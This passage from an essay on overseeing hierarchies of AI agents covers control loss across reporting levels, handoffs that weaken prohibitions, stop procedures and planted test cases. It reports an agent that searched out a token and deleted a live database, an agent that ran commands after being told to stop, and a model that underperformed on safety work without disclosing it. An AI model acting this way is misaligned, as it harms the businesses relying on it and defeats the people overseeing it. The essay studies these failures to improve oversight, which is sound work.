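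AI agents would avoid some of these problems. Moltke couldn't see what Kluck was doing, but the shop's supervisor can open any worker's log. Reading it doesn't interrupt the worker, unlike a call from a colonel in a helicopter. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, and the agents have no such contract to protect. But an agent trained to complete tasks may be too ready to carry on, so the supervisor can't assume that its reports are impartial.

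It is less clear whether agents are more or less prone to threshold drift than people. A new agent with no memory of earlier damage has not grown used to it and might ask why anyone accepted it. But if the agent starts by reading a log in which others have waived the same limit six times, it may treat those waivers as precedent. A change to the shared instructions would also reach all twenty workers at once, while NASA's standards took years to shift.

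AI agents can leave their supervisors even less time to intervene. The Patriot crew had up to a minute, and Milford Haven's operators had several hours between the lightning and the explosion, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database in nine seconds.

Boisjoly and Ebeling saw the same damage as their colleagues but drew a different conclusion, so a better rule for passing on objections could have saved the Challenger crew. Twenty workers running on the same model may all accept the same flaw, leaving no objection to pass on. The shop should therefore have at least one checker that uses a different model or method and can report to the supervisor without going through the lead agents.

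## What is lost as reports and orders pass through several levels?

Reinartz knew about Thiokol's objection to launching *Challenger* and decided not to pass it on. Warnings can also disappear without anyone deciding to withhold them, because everyone who passes one on shortens and rewords it. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this by having each person in a chain reproduce the previous person's version of a story or drawing. In one chain of eighteen people, a drawing of an owl turned into a recognisable cat. People in these chains often believed they had left out only unimportant details.

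### Williamson's model of control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used Bartlett's results to explain why firms don't grow without limit. Suppose that each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what the superior intended, and that nobody further down restores what has gone missing. In a hierarchy with n levels, orders pass between levels n − 1 times, so the fraction of the top person's intentions that takes effect at the bottom is

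A = α^(n − 1).

The shop has four levels, counting the supervisor. If α is 0.9, then A is 0.9³, or 73%, and the twenty workers do about as much useful work as fifteen who understood the supervisor perfectly. Williamson called the missing part "control loss". It occurs even if all the subordinates share their superiors' goals, and it is worse if they don't.

The model also gives a best number of levels. Suppose each manager has five subordinates, and each worker would bring in $100 a day if perfectly directed and costs $60 a day, including a share of the managers' pay. Adding a level multiplies the number of workers by five but cuts what each one brings in by a tenth. With four steps between the top and the bottom, each worker brings in $66 a day, and the firm makes more than it would with three. With five steps, each brings in $59 and the firm runs at a loss. If α were 0.95 instead of 0.9,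 the best number of steps would rise from four to nine, so a small improvement in communication can support a much taller hierarchy.

In *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, Canback (2003) studied 784 large American manufacturers and found that the drawbacks of size reduced growth and profits, although other effects of size increased them. This result fits Williamson's account but doesn't show how much information each level loses.

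If a problem must also be reported up through three steps before the right instruction comes back down through three, both messages arrive intact 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Losses in the two directions can also make each other worse, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) argue in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. A manager with a slightly wrong picture asks slightly wrong questions, and the answers make the picture worse. In eight of their ten simulated runs, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. They conclude that this eventually happens to every organisation, but an earlier version of their simulation, in which the answers got worse only in proportion to the questions, produced no collapse. The mechanism is still plausible, because a supervisor who believes that the only risk is missing orders will ask about totals and never about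 dates.

Williamson's most important assumption is that no level makes up for the losses of another. Some economists have argued that monitoring could make up for them, but Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can't be more faithful than the original. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar limit from information theory to AI agents, whose messages can't hold more relevant information than the material they came from. Bartlett's eighteenth artist had only the seventeenth drawing to work from, but an agent's software can keep the original material, so a higher level can go back and look at it.

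### How many warnings reach the supervisor?

Suppose a worker in the shop has to report a real problem, its lead agent has to pass the report on, and the orchestrating agent has to include it in what the supervisor reads. If each does so with the same probability, independently of the others, the share of problems that the supervisor hears about is that probability cubed:

| Chance that each level passes a problem on | Share that reaches the supervisor |
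|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 51% |
| 0.7 | 34% |

In the last row, every agent passes on most of the problems it learns of, and the supervisor still misses two in three. (The warnings that do arrive are also late, because the reporting delays at each level add up.)

Some of this loss may be acceptable, because the middle levels can also remove false alarms. The detector with a 1% false-alarm rate produced nine real alerts and 100 false ones a day. If the lead agents and the orchestrating agent each pass on 90% of the real alerts but only 30% of the false ones, the supervisor gets about seven real alerts and nine false ones. Reviewing them takes about 80 minutes instead of nine hours. Losing two real alerts a day is tolerable for errors like wrong postcodes, but not for deletions.

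### When the levels fail together

Copies of one model probably overlook many of the same problems, which lets more warnings through a chain of reports. If all three agents overlook exactly the same problems, the other two recognise every problem the worker does, and 90% of problems reach the supervisor instead of 73%.

Shared blind spots do their damage where the shop relies on one agent to catch what another has missed. Suppose all three agents examine the same records and any of them can alert the supervisor directly. The table compares this arrangement with the chain, assuming that each agent misses 10% of problems:

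| How the agents fail | Chain, where all three must pass it on | Direct alerts, where any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 73% | 99.9% |
| Half of each agent's misses are common to all three | 81% | 95% |
| All misses are common to all three | 90% | 90% |

If the agents have identical blind spots, the second and third add nothing, and more frequent reporting doesn't help either. When the failures in a chain are independent each time, a problem that comes up in four successive reports has a 99.5% chance of reaching the supervisor at least once. But agents that don't see it as a problem will leave it out of all four reports. For example, every agent may think that giving duplicate orders new numbers is good housekeeping.

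Agents that rely on one another may also stop judging independently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a correct minority view disappeared after agents criticised one another's answers. In another case, agents working in sequence settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. These are single cases, so they don't show how common either failure is.

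### Summaries of summaries

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much knowledge survives when agents pass on short notes. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. A 300-character note could hold all the rules of a game, and agents that received such a note usually won.

In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. All six models tested did worse in the chain. For four of them, the chain of eight agents did only about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

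Liu then varied what the writer of each note could see. These are the average scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in the last four rounds, on the ten games where its chain lost most:

| Arrangement | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Each note is based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| Each note is based on the full record of all earlier rounds | 3.47 |
| Each new agent gets the full record instead of a note | 4.29 |
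| One agent plays all the rounds | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score, and the length limit lowered it by less than a mark. About 70% of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous summary. For a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, that share was only 40%, because it was also worse at summarising a full record. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol's loss was much smaller, at 0.64 marks, and writing each summary from the full record instead recovered 0.39 marks.

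Scores hardly changed when Liu told the writers to revise the inherited note, or to keep a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Allowing 1,500 characters helped, because a longer note had room for observations as well as conclusions.

Liu's explanation is that some rules become visible only after several rounds. The first agent doesn't recognize a clue and leaves it out, so the next agent can't combine that clue with its own. The same could happen among the shop's workers. Suppose the new database rejects a few orders in each worker's batch, and each worker assumes the records are damaged and doesn't report the rejections. Only an agent that saw all the rejected orders would notice that they came from the competitor the shop once bought.

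The games were small and artificial. Liu's agents also came one after another, whereas a lead agent reads five summaries side by side. Seeing them together may help it spot a pattern, but only if the workers mention the clues.

### Orders that turn into suggestions

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to a prohibition as it is passed to the agent that acts. In each test, a reviewing agent correctly found that an action lacked a required approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and another agent chose what to do without seeing the original policy. In one example, the model still mentioned in the handoff that a security review was missing, but called the review a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The last agent acknowledged the gap and asked to send the document anyway.

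The restriction always survived when the handoff stated it directly. When the handoff left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, the restriction lost its force in 77% of cases, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 61%. Successively shorter summaries weakened 97% of restrictions but led to a forbidden action in only 32% of cases.

These figures don't show how often ordinary handoffs fail. Sun and colleagues chose kinds of handoff that seemed likely to weaken a restriction, and they simulated the series of summaries within a single response. The last agent also worked under a rule that a caveat alone was not a reason to stop.

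Their repairs are more useful to a supervisor. They took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and added back four facts: that the agent must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. In a related test, adding only the order to stop also cut the rate to zero, but adding only the missing condition left it at 73%. "Do not send this until the security team approves it" is therefore a better instruction than "approval is missing."

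Telling the last agent to check its authorisation worked almost as well, with forbidden actions in under 2% of cases. But this did not repair the handoff, so the next agent to rely on it would face the same risk.

### Failures in working systems

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known classification of failures in groups of agents in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They studied 150 records of agents at work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels. The researchers then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

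Those systems ran on older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the categories remain more useful than the frequencies. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, February 2026) applied the categories to 310 attempts by three models to diagnose faults in computer systems. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, showed 2.6 kinds of failure per failed attempt, compared with 5.3 for the weakest.

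In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), the best predictor of failure was wrong verification, where an agent approves an incorrect result. It occurred in 66% of Gemini's failed attempts and 14% of its successful ones. The 310 attempts came from a single troubleshooting agent, not a hierarchy, so they don't measure losses between levels. But a lead agent that accepts a false report of "all orders copied" without checking makes the same mistake one level higher, and the supervisor then receives a false report that two agents have vouched for.

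Later work has added failures specific to delegation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each hold private information. Its failure categories include "scope distortion", related to disobeying a task's specification, and "delegation without integration", related to ignoring another agent's input.

Sometimes the software loses a message before the next agent can read it. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a bug in which one agent handed over to another, but the program added the user's request to the conversation too late, so the second agent received no task.

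### Adding agents that supervise other agents

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested more levels of checking as a remedy for information lost between levels, using questions about medical safety. Its system has three tiers of AI agents, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent rates the risk of a case, states its confidence in that rating, gives its reasons and recommends whether to escalate. One agent's recommendation is enough to start an escalation, but the tier above can refuse the case and send it back with comments.

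With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system did better than every alternative on five benchmarks, though often only slightly. It scored 62.0 on medical triage, against 57.1 for the next best, and 92.0 on a general safety test, against 91.3. Removing the lowest tier reduced performance the most, and putting stronger models in the lower tiers improved it. Both results fit the fact that a danger the lowest tier fails to flag may never reach the upper tiers.

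The system often requested human review when its agents were very confident. Requests made at confidence above 0.90 mostly concerned cases that the system had rated as high or critical risk. An agent can be 95% sure that a case is dangerous, so a rule that escalated only uncertain cases would have kept the most obvious dangers from the doctor. In the shop, a worker that is certain a step will delete live orders has a better reason to ask than one that is unsure about a postcode.

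Two details of the design matter for other hierarchies. A final agent reads every agent's opinion, not just the top tier's conclusion, which limits the loss from repeated summaries. But the upper tier can refuse a case, so it could stop a real warning, much as Reinartz did. The benchmarks consist of separate questions, which are easier to supervise than a week of connected work.

In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed a supervising agent beside the other agents instead of above them. An ordinary program calls in the supervisor when an agent hits an explicit error, repeats itself or receives a very long output. The supervisor can see the history of all the agents' interactions, and it can approve, advise, correct or order a check. On GAIA, a test of general problem-solving, it cut token use by 30% while the success rate stayed at 51%.

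So it made the agents cheaper to run but no more reliable on average. None of its three triggers responds to a short, plausible, wrong answer. When it shortens a long output, the shortened version replaces the original, so the agent that reads it can't tell what was removed. A hierarchy that uses such an agent should keep the original somewhere else.

### Keeping the record and the wording

These remedies have to work even when an agent leaves something out of its own report. In November 2026, OpenAI found that one of its models had done worse on some safety work without saying so. A supervisor therefore can't assume a report is complete, even if every level passes it on unchanged.

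The shop should therefore keep raw logs, written by ordinary software rather than by the agents, beside the summaries. Liu recommends giving the full record to whoever writes the next summary. Storage is cheap, but somebody still has to read the logs. If each of the 20 workers produces 30,000 words in four hours, the orchestrating agent would have to read 600,000 words for every report. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* notes that models may not use all parts of a long text equally well, and that dividing the work among several agents can be better when this happens. A reasonable compromise is for each lead agent to write from its own five workers' logs, and for the orchestrating agent to open the logs only when the four reports conflict or leave a question unanswered.

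Orders need similar protection as they pass down the hierarchy. Foster lists what should be preserved when one agent delegates to another, including authority, budget, constraints, deadlines and the right to revoke the task. Every worker should receive the supervisor's statement of intent word for word, and each prohibition should include what would lift it and who can do so. The main drawbacks are longer instructions and the risk that some workers keep an old copy after the supervisor changes the statement, so each copy needs a version number.

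A program can check some of this. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed checks at every handoff, which compare the output with the original requirements and look for missing fields. Such a check would detect that a lead agent had dropped the rule against changing the old database, but would be less likely to detect that it had kept the rule and described it as a preference.

### A direct line to the supervisor

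Workers also need a way to warn the supervisor without going through the levels in between. If each level passes on 90% of problems independently, a direct line raises the share that reaches the supervisor from 73% to 90%. A direct line can't help with the remaining 10%, which the worker didn't report.

The line brings the supervisor more false alarms, because nobody filters the warnings. If each of the twenty workers used it needlessly once a day, the supervisor would lose 100 minutes a day at five minutes each. The shop should reserve the line for events such as possible permanent loss of orders or an instruction that contradicts the statement of intent. The lead agent should get a copy of each warning, since it may be able to stop the damage sooner, but it shouldn't be able to withdraw the warning.

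Human organisations have tried related arrangements. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's model to simulate dual hierarchies, mentoring and stronger ties between superiors and subordinates in organisations with three to eleven levels.

### The directed telescope

A direct line still depends on the worker to recognise a problem, but commanders can also look for themselves. In *Command in War*, van Creveld writes that regular reports become more general as they rise through the levels, so a commander also needs a "directed telescope", a way to examine any chosen part of the enemy's forces, the terrain or the commander's own army. Napoleon sent trusted officers from his own staff to find out particular things and report directly to him.

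For the shop's supervisor, the telescope is the ability to open any worker's log, query either database or question a worker. It is most useful just before a step that nobody can undo, and wherever two reports disagree or a result looks too good. If one team reports no damaged records while the other three each report hundreds, the supervisor should look at some of its records before reading another summary. (Looking only where something seems wrong will miss unsuspected problems, so the supervisor needs some random checks as well.)

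Suppose the supervisor spends ten minutes on each of two workers' logs every four hours, which takes about 8% of the working day. If only one worker in twenty has a fault and nothing indicates which one, each check has a 10% chance of including that worker. But a misunderstanding shared by all twenty copies should show up in either log, and the supervisor may recognise it at once even though none of the agents did.

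The telescope can do harm when the person using it starts to give orders, as Hentsch did at the Marne. A supervisor that corrects a worker directly also needs to inform the worker's lead agent, which may otherwise give the worker the old instruction again.

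## Can an intervention reach every agent in time?

A supervisor who finds a problem in a worker's log still has to stop it. That takes a decision, and then an order that reaches every agent able to make things worse. The intervention succeeds only if

detection delay + decision time + spreading time < time to irreversible harm.

Spreading time is how long the order takes to reach the last agent it applies to. The time to irreversible harm starts when the problem starts, so some of it has already passed by the time the supervisor learns of the problem.

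### The time condition in the shop

Suppose the shop's agents report every four hours on coordinated schedules, so news takes up to four hours and 20 minutes to reach the supervisor. The supervisor needs 15 minutes to read it and decide. The order then passes through the orchestrating agent and a lead agent to the worker. If each agent reads messages only between steps, and each step takes 10 minutes, the order can take 30 minutes to reach the worker.

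The average worker gets it after 15 minutes. But if the agents are at random points in their steps, the last of the twenty gets it after about 22 minutes on average, and one worker may be enough to do the damage. The table therefore uses the worst case for each delay:

| Problem | How the supervisor learns of it | Detection delay | Decision and spreading | Time to irreversible harm | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
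| Wrong delivery dates, two days before the switch | Scheduled report | 4 h 20 min | 45 min | 48 h | Yes |
| Missing orders, which survive for two hours in a log | Scheduled report | 4 h 20 min | 45 min | 2 h | No |
| The same missing orders | Count every minute | 1 min | 45 min | 2 h | Yes |
| Deleted table with no backup | Immediate alert | Seconds | 45 min | Seconds | No |
| Deleted table that the shop keeps for 48 hours | Immediate alert | Seconds | 45 min | 48 h | Yes |

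If the supervisor is asleep for eight hours when the alert arrives, the missing orders are lost even with a count every minute.

Software can pause the worker before asking the supervisor, so that the supervisor's decision time doesn't delay the intervention. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends choosing the response to each kind of alert in advance. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, a high-priority alert may halt the agent until a person has reviewed it, and a catastrophic malfunction may require terminating the agent and switching to a fallback.

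Pausing loses little working time when somebody is there to answer. The better detector raises 19 alerts a day, and a 15-minute pause for each would idle the shop's twenty workers about 1% of the time. If nobody covers the sixteen hours outside the supervisor's working day, workers that pause overnight wait until morning, and the shop loses about a sixth of its workers' time. That loss may still be acceptable for a job that can finish a day late.

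### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's live database on Friday 24 April 2026 falls far short of the time condition. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that Crane was watching from his computer, but realised something was wrong only when texts arrived because systems were going down. Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive. That is quick for a person, but ten minutes is about 67 times as long as the deletion took.

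More frequent reports would not have saved the database. A report every second would have given Crane about eight seconds to work out that the ID in the command belonged to live data. Stopping the agent would have achieved nothing once Railway had started running the command. The agent's earlier search for an access token was a warning sign, but reporting it would have reliably helped only if the software had paused the agent until Crane replied.

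The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway had offsite backups, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the company had recovered the data by Monday 27 April, though this could not undo Saturday's disruption. A supervisor who estimates the time to irreversible harm therefore has to consider both whether a backup exists and what customers will suffer before the data is restored.

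Only limits set beforehand could have reliably protected the data. A token that could only manage web domains would have made the deletion impossible. A backup outside the volume, which Crane thinks hosting companies should provide, would have reduced the loss to whatever had changed since the last copy. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, which gives people that long, rather than nine seconds, to notice the mistake.

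Another customer had found before PocketOS that the old hold didn't cover the API. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

The new hold may not cover what the shop's workers do, either. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had accidentally deleted data with a command inside a live database and asked for the same recovery PocketOS got. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume. The shop's workers delete tables inside a database, so the shop should build its own hold. It could let workers rename tables but not delete them, and have a separate program delete the renamed tables after 48 hours.

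### From a question to a narrower permission

Most problems leave time for a milder response than a shutdown. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes control software that can do more than allow or deny an action. It can also pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll it back. A supervisor has much the same choices and can also ask a question.

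Asking a question disrupts the work least, but the worker may keep making the mistake while it answers. Its answer may also be wrong, so the supervisor should ask for something it can check. "Show me five orders you copied in the last ten minutes, next to the originals" is more useful than "Are the delivery dates correct?"

Redirecting an agent changes its task without stopping it, but the agents don't all change at the same moment. If the five copying workers each copy ten orders a minute and get a corrected date format after 15 minutes on average, they copy another 750 orders in the old format after the supervisor decides to change it. Somebody then has to work out which orders need correcting, unless each record shows which version of the instruction the worker followed.

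Narrowing permissions can affect a whole branch at once. In Tallam's design, an agent can do only what every link in the chain of delegation above it permits. If the supervisor takes away the first lead agent's permission to write to the new database, its five workers lose that permission too, and so does any agent they have started, even if the supervisor doesn't know it exists. The permissions also expire. If they last five minutes unless a program renews them, the supervisor can cut off an agent that never receives a message by letting its permissions lapse. (The price is that a fault in the renewal program stops everyone.)

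This works only if agents have no other way to get access. Narrowing the PocketOS agent's official permissions wouldn't have cancelled the token it found. Tallam's prototype decides in millionths of a second, which is fast enough to block a nine-second deletion if the rules forbid it. But Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents, and speed doesn't help when the rules permit the harmful action.

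### Stopping a tree of agents

A stop order written as a message works only if the agent obeys it, so a dependable stop takes away the agent's tools instead. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the incident to a critical bug in the feature meant to restrict the agent. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding system to instructions in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget".

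The chance that at least one agent fails to stop also grows with the number of agents. If each of the shop's twenty-five agents has a 99% chance of stopping when told to, independently of the others, there is a 22% chance that at least one carries on. The supervisor therefore needs confirmation that each agent has stopped, preferably from the software that runs the agents.

The order in which agents stop matters too. If the supervisor stops the workers first, a lead agent may treat them as crashed and start replacements. If the supervisor stops a lead agent first, its workers may carry on without it. It is safer to block the creation of new agents everywhere, then stop the existing ones, then check that nothing is still running. Software should send the stop command directly to every agent, which cuts the longest wait from 30 minutes to 10 even if each agent finishes its current step.

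Reaching every agent requires a complete list of them. IMDA points out that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that start other agents, because these systems are generally designed for a single, unique individual. It recommends giving every agent its own identity in a central register, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. In the shop, the register would show a sixth worker in a team that should have five, and the software could refuse database access to any agent not on the list.

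Stopping the agents doesn't cancel the requests they have already made. A worker may have queued 2,000 emails with the wrong delivery dates, and the email service will keep sending them after the worker is stopped. So the supervisor also needs a way to stop the services that carry out the agents' requests. If the email service sends 100 emails a minute, stopping it after five minutes keeps 1,500 of the 2,000 from going out.

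### Half-finished changes

Agents can't always stop immediately without causing problems. Suppose a worker copies an order to a new database by writing the customer's details and then the list of goods. If it stops between the two steps, the new database contains an order with no goods listed. A database can prevent this by treating both steps as one transaction, which either happens completely or not at all.

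Changes that involve several systems are harder to pause safely. If the fourth team pauses after the checkout has moved to the new database but before the warehouse has, new orders go to a database that the warehouse doesn't use. At 30 orders an hour, a two-hour pause leaves 60 orders unpacked. Finishing or reversing the switch would be better than pausing at that point. The plan should therefore mark points where the agents can safely stop, and these should be close together, because the time to reach the next one adds to the spreading time.

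Rolling back undoes good work along with bad. If the shop restores its 09:00 copy of the database at 15:00, it removes six hours of mistakes and also 180 genuine orders. It has to save those orders separately before the restore and add them back afterwards. Other agents may also have used the bad records, for example to calculate refunds, and restoring the database doesn't correct those errors.

Abdelwahab describes a way to keep rollbacks small. On Railway's dashboard, changes to a project collect in a list, where the user can inspect them before any takes effect and discard one without losing the rest. The shop's copying team could similarly write each batch to a holding area first. This would delay every batch slightly, but a supervisor who found an error could discard one batch instead of six hours of orders.

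### When nobody answers

IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when the approval process fails, for instance because supervisors are unreachable or no rule covers a new kind of action. Tallam's design similarly lets an action go ahead only if every relevant control has confirmed it.

This is clearly right for a single deletion, but refusal is not always safe, as the half-finished switch shows. If the fourth team asks whether to move the warehouse and gets no answer, orders pile up while it does nothing. The supervisor should decide beforehand what happens at each such point, for example "If nobody answers within ten minutes, move the checkout back to the old database." The team has to rehearse that reversal first, or it would be trying an untested procedure with nobody available to help.

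A deputy also helps. If the supervisor and a deputy each independently answer within ten minutes 90% of the time, at least one does so 99% of the time. But both may be asleep at three in the morning, so the shop should schedule the switch for when someone is on duty.

The agent also needs to know that a refusal applies to the outcome as well as the command. A worker that can't get permission to delete a table shouldn't empty it instead or look for another token.

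### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe-state requirement matters for agents because it rules out a stop button that leaves a switchover half finished.

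Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Article 14 could apply to a company whose agents screen job applicants, but probably never to a shop whose agents move its order records.

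Article 14 sets no maximum time for a stop, no reporting interval and no level of risk at which a person must step in. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context. The only number it gives is for certain biometric systems, where, with exceptions, at least two people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. More detail may follow. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how providers can comply.

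Singapore's framework is closer to a working manual, but it is guidance to organisations, according to the government's launch notice, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA tells organisations to define their own alert thresholds. Its examples include a delivery route twice as long as the median and too many repeated tool calls within "a specified timeframe", whose length it leaves open.

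A frequency does appear in one of IMDA's case studies. Dayos, an automation company, lets an agent handle 60% of its internal IT tickets, such as password resets and access requests, with no engineer involved. The person who filed the ticket confirms the solution, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos justifies this by saying that every such action is reversible. But by the time condition, the audit is a safeguard only against mistakes that stay reversible for more than two weeks. If the agent grants access to an impostor, the company can withdraw it later, but can't recall the files the impostor has copied. (The impostor would also have been happy to confirm the solution.)

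Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its own AI models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft is asking for feedback. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

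An agent that kept to the second of these promises would have left PocketOS's credentials mismatched and the database intact. Accepting shutdown is valuable too, since a supervisor can't rely on a stop that an agent resists. But that promise sets no deadline, so a willing agent that reads its messages every ten minutes can keep doing damage for up to ten minutes after the supervisor sends a stop.

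A single legal time limit would probably not work, because the time to irreversible harm ranges from seconds for a deletion to days for a wrong date. A better rule would require each organisation to state how long it needs to stop all its agents, and to prove it in a timed test. Any action that could do permanent harm in less time than that would need a block, a hold or prior approval.

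## How can a supervisor find out that the thresholds are wrong?

A supervisor who can stop every agent in ten minutes still needs an alert when something is wrong. The number of alerts doesn't show whether the triggers work, because that number depends on both how many problems occur and what share of them the triggers catch. Five real alerts in a week could mean that the triggers caught all of five problems or a tenth of fifty.

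A sudden silence is more suspicious when alerts are normally frequent. If the shop's detector normally raises 19 alerts a day, a day with no alerts almost certainly means that it has broken. But a trigger that fires once a week on average will not fire at all in about one fortnight in seven, even when it works perfectly.

A silence of this kind occurred at Anthropic, whose models normally run with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 people hired through outside vendors gave feedback on the models. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have blocked, so nobody reviewing that log could have noticed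 a problem. A daily test message that the classifiers should block would probably have exposed the fault on the first day.

### Planted cases

That test message is a planted case, a problem created on purpose to see whether the system catches it. In the shop, a colleague of the supervisor could hide 50 faults in the test copy of the database, including wrong dates and duplicate order numbers. The supervisor can't plant the faults themselves, because they would recognise them. Suppose the workers report 48 of the faults, 46 of the reports reach the supervisor, and the supervisor deals correctly with 45. The catch rate for the whole hierarchy is 90%, and the counts at each stage show where the five misses happened.

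Fifty cases give only a rough estimate. At 95% confidence, the true catch rate for faults like these is between about 78% and 97%. With ten harmful actions a day, the shop could be missing anywhere from one every three days to two a day.

The average catch rate can also be high when the hierarchy often misses one kind of error. If the 50 cases were ten each of five kinds of error, all five misses might be wrong dates, and the hierarchy would have caught only half of those. Even for a kind where it caught all ten, the true catch rate could be as low as 69%.

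Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, raised this doubt about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The shop should therefore base its planted cases on real past mistakes and make them look like ordinary work. A request to delete a table called "safety_test", for example, would reveal very little about how a worker normally behaves.

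### Why people miss rare problems

Planted cases test the supervisor as well as the agents, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% or fewer of searches.

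Experience doesn't remove the effect, which also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016). Harmful actions in the shop are even rarer, at 1 in 1,000.

When targets are rare, people decide more quickly that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) notes that they then find fewer real targets but also raise fewer false alarms. A supervisor who wrongly refuses fewer requests over time may therefore think their judgment is improving when they are missing more requests they should have refused. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

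Many attempts to stop people missing rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including filming people as they search, making them wait before they answer, and showing them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at. Having two people search has had mixed results. Larger rewards for finding rare targets help somewhat, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

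Planted targets have done better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of searches. Adding 50 searches with feedback made the students better at finding the real Ts, without more false alarms. For one group, half of the extra searches contained a T, and for the other, all of them did. The first group did its extra searches in one block and the second had them scattered among the others, but the benefit was about the same. (In an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group, a similar method did increase false alarms.)

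In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit was larger for the letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes but didn't make them search more thoroughly. If the shop plants only dangerous deletions, the supervisor may get better at spotting deletions but not wrong dates.

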